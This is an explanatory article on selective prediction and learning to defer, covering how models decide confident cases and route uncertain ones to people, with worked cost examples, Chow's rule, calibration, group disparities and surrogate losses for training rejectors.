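# Learning to defer and selective prediction: AI systems that decide confident cases and send uncertain ones to people

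## What these systems do and where they are used

Selective prediction and learning to defer are two machine learning methods for dividing decisions between a model and people. In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstains. In learning to defer, developers use data on how well the model and a human expert each perform to train a system that chooses which one should answer each case. Passing a case to a person is called deferral. Both methods build on the idea of a classifier that can reject a case, which goes back to theoretical work that C. K. Chow published in 1970.

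The main attraction is volume. Many AI tools give a recommendation on each case and leave the decision to a person. As *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, points out, that approach does not scale, because a person still has to make every decision. Deferral lets the model finish some of the work by itself. It can also improve accuracy, since models and people tend to make different mistakes. Applications include:

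- Content moderation: a model rules on clear-cut messages and moderators read the ambiguous ones, such as sarcasm, in an example that Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) use throughout their survey *AI, Meet Human*.
- Wildlife conservation: a model discards blank photographs from automatic cameras and people check the doubtful ones.
- Glaucoma screening: the system in *MPD²-Router* (2026) chooses between a model and several human experts.
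- Orthopaedics: the system in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) accepts some predictions automatically and defers others for review.
- Power grids: the system in *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) handles 63% of events automatically and routes 37% to human review.
- Business software: *READY or Not* (2026) evaluates software agents together with the human review that handles the cases they escalate.

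Online platforms already depend heavily on moderators working alongside models, according to Punzi and colleagues. The other systems are research projects whose results come from studies, not routine use.

### One case from input to outcome

The wildlife cameras are the simplest example. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) uses photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten contain no animal, because heat or wind set the camera off. The task is to sort these blank images from the rest.

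For example, the input might be a photograph with a few distant shapes on the horizon. A group of models gives it a score between 0 and 1 for their confidence that an animal is present, where 0.98 means almost certainly an animal and 0.02 means almost certainly none. The deferral rule has two cut-offs. If the score lies between them, the photograph goes to a person, whose answer replaces the models' answer. Otherwise, the models' answer stands and nobody looks at the photograph.

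Bondi and colleagues chose the cut-offs by searching a grid of possible pairs for the one that gave the combined system the highest accuracy on past data, subject to a cap on how many images people would have to review. A single human volunteer was right on 96.1% of the images and the models on 97.2%. Deferring just 1% of images gave a higher expected accuracy than either. A perfect choice between model and person on every image would have reached 99.4%, so there was not a great deal left to win. (The human answers behind these figures came from volunteers who had labelled the images without a model's involvement.)

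The last step is the outcome, meaning whether the final answer was right. Several volunteers had labelled each photograph, so the researchers could treat their consensus as the correct answer and check against it. An organisation using such a system day to day usually has no label to check against for the photographs the model handled alone.

### The basic terms, with a worked example

Suppose an organisation receives 10,000 cases a week, of varying difficulty. The numbers below are invented, and chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

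| Type of case | Cases per week | Model accuracy | Human accuracy | Errors if the model decides | Errors if people decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8,000 | 99% | 98% | 80 | 160 |
| Middling | 1,000 | 85% | 95% | 150 | 50 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 65% | 85% | 350 | 150 |
| All | 10,000 | 94.2% | 96.4% | 580 | 360 |

The model alone makes 580 errors and people alone make 360. If the model takes the easy cases and people take the rest, the total is 80 + 50 + 150 = 280, even though people review only a fifth of the cases. Sending people 2,000 cases at random would result in about 536 errors on average, so most of the improvement over the model alone comes from choosing which cases to send.

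Coverage is the share of all cases that the model decides without a person, here 80%. The deferred set is the 2,000 cases that go to people; some papers call it the rejection set. The other 8,000 are closed cases, which the model decided and no person looked at. A mistake in a closed case is a silent error. There are 80 silent errors a week, and nobody in the organisation knows which cases they are in. The rejector is the part of the system that chooses whether the model or a person decides a case.

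Selective risk is the model's error rate on the cases it decides itself. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, give the standard definitions. Let g(x) equal 1 if the model answers case x and 0 if it abstains, and let the loss ℓ equal 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then

coverage = E[g(X)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)]

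where f(X) is the model's answer, Y is the truth and E is the average over all cases. In the example, the silent errors are 0.8% of all cases and coverage is 80%, so the selective risk is 1%.

Selective risk and some related measures do not count the errors people make on deferred cases. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* defines risk reduction as the fall in automatically accepted errors compared with a system that accepts everything. In the invented example, these errors fall from 580 to 80, a reduction of 86%. But people make 200 errors on the deferred set, and including them brings the reduction down to 52%. *READY or Not* avoids this problem by evaluating human review as part of the system. The example also shows why reviewers can look worse after deferral begins. Their error rate rises from 3.6% on all cases to 10% on the deferred set, although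 their skill has not changed.

Research on alarms provides two further terms for what people do. Compliance means acting when an automated system raises a flag, and reliance means not acting because it has raised none. A deferral is a kind of flag, so a reviewer who opens and examines a deferred case is complying, while the organisation that leaves the 8,000 closed cases alone is relying. The distinction matters because reliance leaves silent errors uncorrected, and careful work on the deferred cases does not reduce them.

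### Three arrangements that are easy to confuse

In the systems described so far, the model alone decides the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to people. Two other arrangements use similar scores and often go by the same names.

In some systems, a person decides every case and the system controls only whether that person sees the model's advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) studied 259 clinicians who made treatment decisions for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, described in written cases. The model estimated the likelihood of each of three possible causes. When the researchers' mechanism identified an estimate as potentially harmful, the screen replaced it with a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The paper calls this selective prediction, "also known as AI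 deferral", but the clinicians still made every treatment decision, so the system closed no cases itself and did not reduce the number of decisions people had to make.

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, draw the line clearly: learning to defer allocates cases, whereas their own method allocates information to a person who always decides. Their system estimates the value of showing advice on a case x as

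VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

where r₀ is the expected human error without the advice and r₁ the expected error with it. It shows advice only where this value is positive and large enough to fit a budget. On a task of spotting fraudulent emails, using recorded human decisions, people were right about 79% of the time without advice and 76% when they always saw it. Showing advice on the best-chosen cases raised accuracy to about 81%.

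The remaining arrangement uses the score to decide how many people look at a case. Breast screening is the usual example. Where two radiologists would ordinarily read each mammogram, a low score can mean that only one does. In the invented example, assigning one reader to each easy case and two to each of the others would reduce weekly readings from 20,000 to 12,000 without the system closing any case on its own. The nearest equivalent to a silent error is an error by a lone reader that a second would have caught. If the designers later let the lowest-scoring cases through with no reader, those cases fall under the first arrangement.

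### What carries over from one arrangement to another

Some of the best evidence comes from *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026), a working paper that compared several designs in one experiment. Members of the public judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each one was. When GPT-4o decided the confident cases and people decided the rest, accuracy was 74.7%, or 74.9% if people also saw the model's probability. The model alone scored 73.3%. People who judged every statement themselves scored 72.3% with the model's probability and 68.9% without it.

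Advice helped people, but they would have done even better by following it whenever the model was confident. Deferral prevented them from overruling good answers. An earlier experiment with radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar similarly suggested that, unless people's mistakes in using AI advice can be corrected, the best design gives each case to either a person or the AI, and rarely to a person assisted by AI. The advantage in the fact-checking task was modest, though, and depends on the model. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger system from 2026, the best design would beat full automation by only 0.4 percentage points.

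The fact-checking experiment also tested whether findings from one design transfer to others. The researchers measured how accurate people were when shown advice on every statement, then used those measurements to predict the results of the other designs. Every prediction was within about 1.6 percentage points of the actual result. This is encouraging, but the statements were short, politically neutral and either true or false, and none of the designs hid advice only when the model was unsure.

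In medicine, Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians behaved differently when they knew the model had withheld an estimate than when no AI was involved. They also warn that conclusions from simpler tasks, where people see either all of the model's output or none of it, do not directly transfer to tasks where people see part of it. The wildlife study used one of these simpler tasks. Its findings about how people handle deferred photographs are relevant to clinicians who see only part of a model's output, but they cannot show how those clinicians will behave.

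Evidence about whether people follow advice applies even more narrowly. In the email task, Giacchetta and colleagues found that participants followed the system's advice 85% of the time when it was unrequested and 96% of the time when they had asked for it. This could matter for deferred cases if the reviewer sees the model's suggestion. It doesn't apply to cases the system closes itself, because nobody is there to accept or reject the suggestion. A study in which people decide every case also can't measure the harm from silent errors, because none occur in it.

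The reasoning about when to show advice carries over to deferral better than the numbers do. Showing advice on the emails where a classifier was least certain never beat showing no advice, because uncertainty measures how hard a case is, not how much the advice would help. *MPD²-Router* argues that a clinical system must likewise consider both whether the model is unsure and whether the human is likely to improve the result. A rule based only on the model's confidence works well in the invented example because people there do better on every case that is difficult for the model, which may not be true of real cases.

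## How a confidence threshold decides what to defer

The simplest deferral rules depend only on the model's confidence, not on the person who would receive the case. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best possible rule for a system that may refuse to classify an input, and shows how the system's error and refusal rates depend on each other. It followed Chow's first paper on character recognition, published in 1957.

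### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a deferral costs d. Let p be the probability of the class that the model considers most likely. If the model answers, it picks that class and is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of answering is 1 − p. Deferring costs d whatever the truth turns out to be. Deferring is therefore cheaper when

1 − p > d, or equivalently p < 1 − d

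Say an error costs £200 and a review costs £10. Then d is 10/200 = 0.05 and the threshold is 0.95. If the model's most likely class has a probability of 0.97, the expected cost of an error is £6, so the model should answer. At 0.90 the expected cost is £20, so it should defer the case for a £10 review. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. With two classes, the model should never defer if a review costs more than half as much as an error, because the more likely class always has a probability of at least 0.5.

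*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying the rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold each case's probability falls on. If the threshold is 0.8, cases at 0.88 and 0.96 are treated the same.

Chow's rule, however, treats the reviewer as never wrong, since the £10 covers only the reviewer's time. In the invented example of 10,000 weekly cases, sending the middling and hard cases to people costs £20,000 in reviews, and the 80 silent errors cost another £16,000. Chow's rule counts only this £36,000. But the reviewers also make 200 errors, which cost £40,000, so the true total is £76,000. That is still well below the £116,000 cost of letting the model decide everything, but the threshold is no longer right. If reviewers get 5% of deferred cases wrong, each deferral costs £20 and the threshold should be 0.90. If they get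 15% wrong, it should be 0.80. Human error also varies from case to case, which is why learning to defer compares the model with the person on each one.

### Reading a risk-coverage curve

Many organisations can't quantify how bad an error is. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where it is hard to say how bad either a mistake or a handover would be. An organisation in this position can set a maximum selective risk (the error rate on the cases the model decides) and seek the highest coverage within that limit, or it can fix the coverage and seek the lowest selective risk.

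In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that both versions lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's. The model answers when its expected error on a case is below a threshold and abstains when it is above. Cases exactly at the threshold sometimes require a random choice. The three versions differ only in how they set the threshold.

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk on the vertical axis against coverage on the horizontal axis for all the available thresholds. The right-hand end shows the model's error rate when it decides every case, and moving left means raising the threshold and deferring more. Deferring at random would give a flat line, because it leaves the average error rate unchanged. The further the curve drops below that line, the better the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones.

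*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models used as content moderators, compares abstaining at random with abstaining on the least confident cases, both at 50% coverage. Selective risk was lower with confidence-based abstention for all six models. It fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 46.4% to 33.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B would still be of little use as a moderator, because it got a third of the more confident half of its decisions wrong.

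The curve is easy to misread because selective risk is an average over every case the model accepts. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied their method to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The first two columns below give their test results. The other two are calculated from those results, using the £200 and £10 costs above and assuming the reviewer is never wrong.

| Coverage | Selective risk | Error rate among the cases added since the row above | Saving per case, compared with reviewing everything |
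|---|---|---|---|
| 78.6% | 0.9% | – | £6.41 |
| 84.7% | 1.5% | 9% | £5.94 |
| 89.7% | 2.6% | 22% | £4.29 |
| 93.2% | 3.8% | 34% | £2.24 |
| 96.0% | 4.9% | 40% | £0.27 |

Chow's rule applies to the third column. At these prices, the model should not decide any case with more than a 5% chance of error, so even raising coverage from 78.6% to 84.7% loses money. In the bottom row, the model is right on more than 95% of the cases it decides but wrong on about 40% of the last cases it took on. A manager who looked only at the second column might accept that row.

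The last column follows from an identity in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). If t is the confidence threshold that the costs imply, then

utility = coverage × (1 − selective risk − t)

in units of the cost of an error. With t at 0.95, the model's answers are worth having only while selective risk stays below 5%.

Researchers often summarise the risk-coverage curve by the area under it. Franc and colleagues show that this area is the expected selective risk if every target coverage is equally likely. An organisation that intends to run at 80% coverage learns more from the curve near 80% than from the total area.

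### Setting the threshold and what a guarantee covers

To set a threshold, developers need labelled cases they did not use to train the model, because models tend to be too confident on their own training data. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe how to choose a threshold for a given coverage by taking a percentile of the model's confidence scores on these held-out cases. For 80% coverage, the threshold is the 20th percentile.

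A target for selective risk takes more care, since a threshold can look good on a small sample by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method works as follows:

1. Sort the labelled cases by confidence and try a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the model's errors among the cases above the threshold.
3. From that count, calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, using the binomial distribution.
4. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise raise it.
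5. Repeat, halving the range each time, and adjust the bound for the number of thresholds tried.

The method guarantees that the true selective risk is below the bound with a chosen probability, which was 99.9% in the experiments. On CIFAR-10, a target of 1% error gave a bound of 0.99%, and the model had a 0.92% error rate on fresh test data at 78.6% coverage.

To guarantee an error limit of 1% with 99.9% probability, the formula would require nearly 700 labelled cases above the threshold, even if the model made no errors on them. This is before any adjustment for trying several thresholds.

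The guarantee sets no minimum coverage. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, a 2% error target left the model deciding only about a quarter of the images. If the confidence score is bad enough, the bound can end up far from the target. And because the limit applies to the average over all accepted cases, it doesn't guarantee a low error rate for any particular case or group of people.

The most important condition is that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled sample. A hospital that sets its threshold using last year's patients has no guarantee this year if its patients, scanners or referral habits have changed.

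Conformal methods, a related family, also use held-out data. Basic conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers that contains the true one with, say, 95% probability, and a simple deferral rule lets the model decide only when the set has one member. (In that literature, "coverage" usually means the chance that the set contains the truth, not the share of cases a model decides.) A newer version, conformal risk control, limits the expected value of a chosen loss, such as the rate of missed positives. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) uses it to choose thresholds for language models, with attention to separate groups of cases. The standard versions also need new cases to resemble the old ones, but researchers have developed variants for data that changes over time.

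### Where the score fails

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right. Chow's rule depends on calibration. Suppose a model reports 96% confidence on a group of cases but is right on only 88% of them. With a threshold of 0.95, it decides them all at an expected cost of £24 each, when a review would have cost £10.

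*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which worked better on remote-sensing images. Separate thresholds make sense if a model is overconfident about one class but not another.

Setting the threshold on labelled data can often correct for poor calibration. The threshold depends only on the order of the scores, so it will work even if a model overstates its confidence everywhere, as long as the answers more likely to be right get higher scores. Geifman and El-Yaniv make this point about the softmax response, the highest of the values a neural network outputs for the possible classes. These values add up to 1 and look like probabilities, but a deferral rule can treat them as just a ranking.

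A bad ranking is a more serious problem, and some confidence scores rank cases much better than others. On ImageNet at 60% coverage, thresholding the softmax response gave 10% error. The same network gave more than 20% error when the confidence score was based on how much its output varied across repeated runs with random parts switched off.

#### Unfamiliar inputs

Low confidence usually means that a case lies close to the boundary between two classes. But an input unlike anything in the training data can lie far from that boundary, and the model may then be very confident but wrong. Ruggieri and Pugnana call withholding a prediction in the first case ambiguity rejection and in the second novelty rejection. Novelty rejection needs a different score that measures how unusual the input is. In one medical example they cite, the system withholds predictions for patients younger than those in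 its training data, however confident the model is. Some recent methods combine both kinds of score.

A confidence threshold alone doesn't protect an organisation from errors that are among the model's most confident answers. Raising the threshold won't help much, because most of them would still be above it.

#### Groups for whom abstaining widens the gap

A threshold can also raise accuracy overall while lowering it for some people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained models on five datasets in which a misleading clue usually accompanies the right answer. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lung from chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube and miss patients with fluid but no tube, who may still be undiagnosed.

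Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more. The results for the group with the lowest starting accuracy were much less encouraging:

- On CelebA, where the task is to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy for this group fell as the model abstained more.
- On the X-rays and two other datasets, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% when coverage was cut to half. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20.

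Simple arithmetic explains the CelebA result. Suppose a model is right on 40 of 100 cases from one group, and its ten least confident answers are right about half the time. Deferring those ten removes five right answers and five wrong ones, leaving 35 right out of 90, or 39%. In a group where the model starts with 90 right, the same step leaves 85 out of 90, or 94%. Jones and colleagues proved more generally that if the distribution of confidence over right and wrong answers is symmetric and meets a condition on its shape, abstaining steadily raises accuracy for a group that starts at or above 50% and steadily lowers it for one that starts below.

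They also compared each model with a hypothetical one that made the same number of right and wrong predictions but spread them without regard to group. The real models did substantially worse for the worst-off group, so the threshold added to the disparity.

As a remedy, they trained the model to minimise its loss on whichever group it handled worst. The groups then had similar accuracies before any abstention, and abstaining improved accuracy for all of them, though small gaps remained on two datasets. This method requires a group label for each training example, which many organisations don't have. The study evaluated only the model's own answers, not how accurately people decide the deferred cases or whether a threshold sends people some classes much more often than others.

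### When a higher threshold improves accuracy

Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, sets out the exact condition under which raising the threshold never lowers accuracy on the cases the model decides. There must be no "inversion zones". For any two confidence levels a < b,

accuracy of cases between a and b ≤ accuracy of cases at b or above

When the threshold drops from b to a, the model also decides the cases with confidence between a and b. Its new accuracy is a weighted average of its accuracy on these cases and on those it already decided, so accuracy rises if and only if the model is more accurate on the added cases. Lowering the threshold never raises accuracy if cases with higher confidence always have at least as high a chance of being right, though this condition is stronger than necessary.

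Doku admits that the theorem is straightforward. Its practical use is to check whether accuracy ever falls as confidence rises, by sorting labelled cases into bands of confidence. Jones and colleagues' results suggest checking each group separately, because on CelebA the worst-off group would fail even though the pooled data would pass.

To explain why inversions occur, Doku distinguishes structural uncertainty, where the system has too little data about a case, from contextual uncertainty, where circumstances have changed. The experiments used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, and measured confidence by how many earlier ratings the system had for the user or the film. When the system had to predict ratings for new users, the typical error fell steadily, from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points, as it abstained on more predictions, up to the least confident quarter. When it had to predict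 later ratings from earlier ones, the error fell at first, from 1.027 to 1.021, and then rose to 1.035, which is worse than not abstaining at all. People's tastes had changed, and the number of earlier ratings did not reflect that.

Resetting the thresholds on recent data did not help, because the score still ranked the predictions badly. Training five models and measuring how much they disagreed worked considerably better, but did not remove every inversion. The distinction is a useful guide but not yet an established rule, because the evidence on change over time comes mainly from this one dataset and all the tests used stored data.

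A system can pass the check and still decide too few cases to be useful. Doku also tested a model that assigned 10,000 hospital patients to care pathways. It had no inversions, and its accuracy rose from 35% with no threshold to 98.6% with a threshold of 0.95. But at that threshold, the model decided only about 90 of the 10,000 cases.

### Confidence in language models

A developer can also ask a language model to decide for itself when to abstain. Recent studies suggest that this works poorly, even when the model's confidence contains useful information.

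Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose λ points and an abstention would score 0. Under this form of Chow's rule, a model should answer only when its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.95 for a penalty of 19. Even with a penalty of 100, the models answered almost every question. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made hardly any difference.

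Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, using the confidence each model had stated. This improved the scores of all ten models they list on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. But when the penalty for a wrong answer was high, all ten still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by 47 to 85 percentage points on average, and no threshold rule can work well when confidence is that inaccurate. These were 2025 models answering questions chosen to be extremely difficult, so the gap may differ for newer models or routine work.

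The wording of the instruction can matter more than the threshold in it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested small open models on factual questions. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 then lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. A developer who saw only the first result could easily think the model was being careful. Larger models may respond better. Moon reports that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they too scored worse than a model that always abstained.

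A model's confidence can still give some indication of whether its answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, in every combination of model and dataset. How well confidence matches accuracy depends heavily on how developers measure it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found a higher calibration error for confidence that models stated in words (0.16 to 0.27) than for confidence calculated from their output probabilities and then recalibrated (0.03 to 0.11).

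*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two confidence scores. One was the average probability a model gave to the words of its answer, and the other came from asking the same model to check that answer. For one model on a set of school science questions, switching from the first score to the second raised the share of questions it could answer at a 10% error rate from 0.9% to 46.3%. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the gain was modest and another simple probability score did better. Some developers now train the confidence score directly. The method in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model for confidence scores that let it answer more questions at a chosen level of risk.

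For now, it is safer to take a confidence score from the model and apply the threshold outside it, so that raising the threshold can only reduce coverage. This still depends on suitable labelled data. Moon recalibrated a confidence score on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another. At a threshold of 0.75, the result was worse than giving the model the option to write "I abstain".

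## How a system learns when a person would do better

Even a well-calibrated confidence score estimates only how likely the model is to be right. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) coined the term "learning to defer" for methods that also consider who will receive the case. Their example is a melanoma detector that performs badly on melanomas without pigment. Because the model is unsure about those cases, a confidence threshold would send them to a doctor, even if the doctor is worse at spotting them.

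The older approach, rejection with a fixed penalty, is provably a special case of learning to defer. Learning to defer reduces to it when the person's expected loss is the same on every case. So modelling the person is worthwhile only if their accuracy varies from case to case in a way the system can partly predict.

In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) studied photographs of the retina used to detect diabetic eye disease. Doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the model about 4%. But the doctors were less likely to be wrong than the model on about 5% of the photographs, so the model's lower average error rate was not enough reason to automate every case.

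### The combined loss and the best rule

As before, f(x) is the model's answer, Y is the truth and ℓ is the 0-or-1 loss. Let M be the person's answer, and let r(x) equal 1 if the rejector sends the case to the person and 0 if the model decides it. The loss for the whole system is

L(f, r) = E[(1 − r(X)) · ℓ(f(X), Y) + r(X) · ℓ(M, Y)]

L is the share of all cases decided wrongly, whether by the model or by the person it defers to. In the invented example, the two make 280 errors in 10,000 cases, so L is 2.8%.

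The rejector can choose separately for each case, so the best rule minimises the loss one case at a time. Deferring case x gives an expected loss of 1 − P(M = Y | x). If the model answers, the best it can do is pick the most likely class, with an expected loss of 1 − max P(Y = y | x), where the maximum is over the classes y. Deferring is therefore at least as good when

P(M = Y | x) ≥ max P(Y = y | x)

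The system should defer when the person's chance of being right on a case is at least as high as the model's. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove this in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. A person can beat even the best possible model because they may have information that the model's input lacks, such as the result of an extra test.

Reviews also cost money. At the earlier prices of £200 per error and £10 per review, each deferral adds c = 0.05 to the loss, and the rule becomes

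P(M = Y | x) − max P(Y = y | x) ≥ c

The person now has to be at least five percentage points more accurate than the model. (If the person were never wrong, this would be Chow's rule.) Applied to the three types of case, it gives:

| Type of case | Model accuracy | Human accuracy | Expected cost if the model decides | Expected cost if a person decides | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 98% | £2 | £14 | Model |
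| Middling | 85% | 95% | £30 | £20 | Person |
| Hard | 65% | 85% | £70 | £40 | Person |

A confidence threshold of 0.95 would give the same allocation. The two rules differ when human accuracy varies within a type. Suppose the 1,000 hard cases fall into two groups. People are right on 99% of the first 600 and 64% of the other 400, while the model is right on 65% of each group. A confidence threshold sends all 1,000 to people. The new rule leaves the group of 400 to the model, which saves £4,000 in reviews and another £800 by avoiding four errors.

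When the model is already trained, the system compares the expert's chance of being right with the model's actual chance, which may be lower than the best possible model's. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) states that the system should then defer if the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than the cost of calling the expert.

### Turning the loss into something a computer can minimise

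Developers usually train a neural network by making many small adjustments to its parameters, each in the direction that reduces the loss. This doesn't work with L, because L counts errors. It stays the same under most small adjustments and jumps when a decision changes, so developers can't use it to tell which way to adjust the parameters. The classifier and the rejector also depend on each other, since the best classifier depends on which cases the rejector leaves to it.

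Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the real loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the model, gives the best rule. Mozannar and Sontag found the first consistent surrogate for learning to defer with more than two classes.

They treat deferral as an extra class. The network produces a score for each ordinary class and one for "defer", and the softmax function converts these scores into positive shares that add up to 1. If y is the true class, m the person's answer, q(y) the share of the true class and q(defer) the share of deferral, then the loss on a training case is

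−log q(y) − 1(m = y) · log q(defer)

where 1(m = y) is 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise.

The first term is the standard cross-entropy loss for classifiers, which is small when the true class has a large share. The second term is small when deferral has a large share, but it applies only to cases the person got right. Otherwise, the network learns only to classify. When both terms apply, there is a trade-off between them because the shares have to add up to 1.

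Averaging over many cases with the same features shows why the result is correct. Write h for P(M = Y | x), the person's chance of being right. Each class then has an average weight of P(Y = y | x) and deferral has a weight of h. The loss is smallest when the shares are proportional to these weights, which add up to 1 + h:

q(y) = P(Y = y | x) / (1 + h)

q(defer) = h / (1 + h)

The shares all have the same denominator, so picking the largest one applies the best rule. In a hard case with two classes, the model's probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35 and the person's accuracy is 0.85. The shares are 0.35 and 0.19 for the two classes and 0.46 for deferring, so the system defers. In an easy case, the shares are 0.500, 0.005 and 0.495, so the system leaves the case to the model by a narrow margin.

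For cases the person got right, Mozannar and Sontag also add an optional weight to the first term. A weight below 1 makes the classifier concentrate on cases the person gets wrong. This can help a small model, but it makes the loss inconsistent. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) later showed that the softmax loss belongs to a much wider family of consistent surrogates.

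### Problems with the first surrogate

#### Impossible probabilities

To apply the five-point margin, an organisation needs an estimate of h. Rearranging the formula above gives h = q(defer) / (1 − q(defer)), which exceeds 1, and so cannot be a probability, whenever deferral has more than half the total share. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that this happened on 39.4% of test images in a CIFAR-10 experiment with a simulated expert. The system could still make good decisions despite these invalid estimates.

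They replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no estimate for each class and another for whether the person is right. The average gap between the person's estimated and actual accuracy fell from 7.6% to 3.0%, even though they had capped the softmax's impossible values at 1 before measuring its gap. The change did not reduce accuracy. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) later showed that the problem came from the symmetry of the loss, not the softmax itself, and that an asymmetric softmax version gives valid probabilities.

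#### A review cost that weakens the classifier

Adding the review cost directly to the surrogate causes a different problem. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that a fixed cost c also gives weight to every wrong class. With K classes, on a case where the person is sure to be wrong, the ideal share of class y becomes

(P(Y = y | x) + c) / (1 + K · c)

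With 100 classes and a cost of 0.05, a class that is certain to be right gets a share of 0.175, and each of the others gets 0.008. Without the cost, the shares would be 1 and 0. The right class still has the largest share, but the gap is much smaller, and a network with limited data can easily miss it. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, the classifier's accuracy fell even on its training data as the cost rose.

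Narasimhan and colleagues propose two fixes. The first is to train with no review cost, estimate both probabilities and add the cost only when comparing them, so an organisation can change the cost of a review without retraining. The second is to freeze the trained classifier and train only the rejector, with the cost included.

#### No efficient method in the worst case

The consistency guarantee does not apply when the developer restricts the form of the model, for example to linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. An efficient algorithm can find a perfect linear classifier if one exists. But Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Who Should Predict?* that finding a good linear classifier and linear rejector together is NP-hard, even when a perfect pair exists. No efficient algorithm can guarantee an error rate even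 slightly below 50%, unless NP and RP, two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different, are the same.

In the proof, the person always answers "no". The system therefore answers "yes" only if the rejector gives the case to the model and the model predicts "yes", so its "yes" region is the overlap of two half-spaces. Learning such an overlap from examples was already known to be hard.

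For problems of moderate size, they wrote an exact method that uses integer programming. They also proposed a new surrogate:

−2 log(q(y) + 1(m = y) · q(defer))

When the person is right, this loss is small if either the true class or deferral has a large share. The earlier surrogate penalised the classifier for failing to learn a case even if the system would defer it.

In a test on artificial data where a perfect pair existed, both new methods came close to zero error and all the earlier ones failed. On noisier data, where the best possible error was 7.5%, the exact method reached 11.2%, the new surrogate 17.8% and the best earlier method 21.4%. The differences were much smaller on real datasets, where the new surrogate was only competitive with the best of the others. The hardness result rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't mean training will fail on a typical problem.

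Mozannar and colleagues could not establish whether their surrogate was also Bayes-consistent. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) looks for losses with both guarantees.

### Joint training or a rejector added afterwards

Developers can train the classifier and rejector together, using the surrogate losses of Mozannar and Sontag or of Verma and Nalisnick. In two-stage training, they finish the classifier first and then fit a rejector to it. An organisation that buys a model it can't retrain has to use two-stage training.

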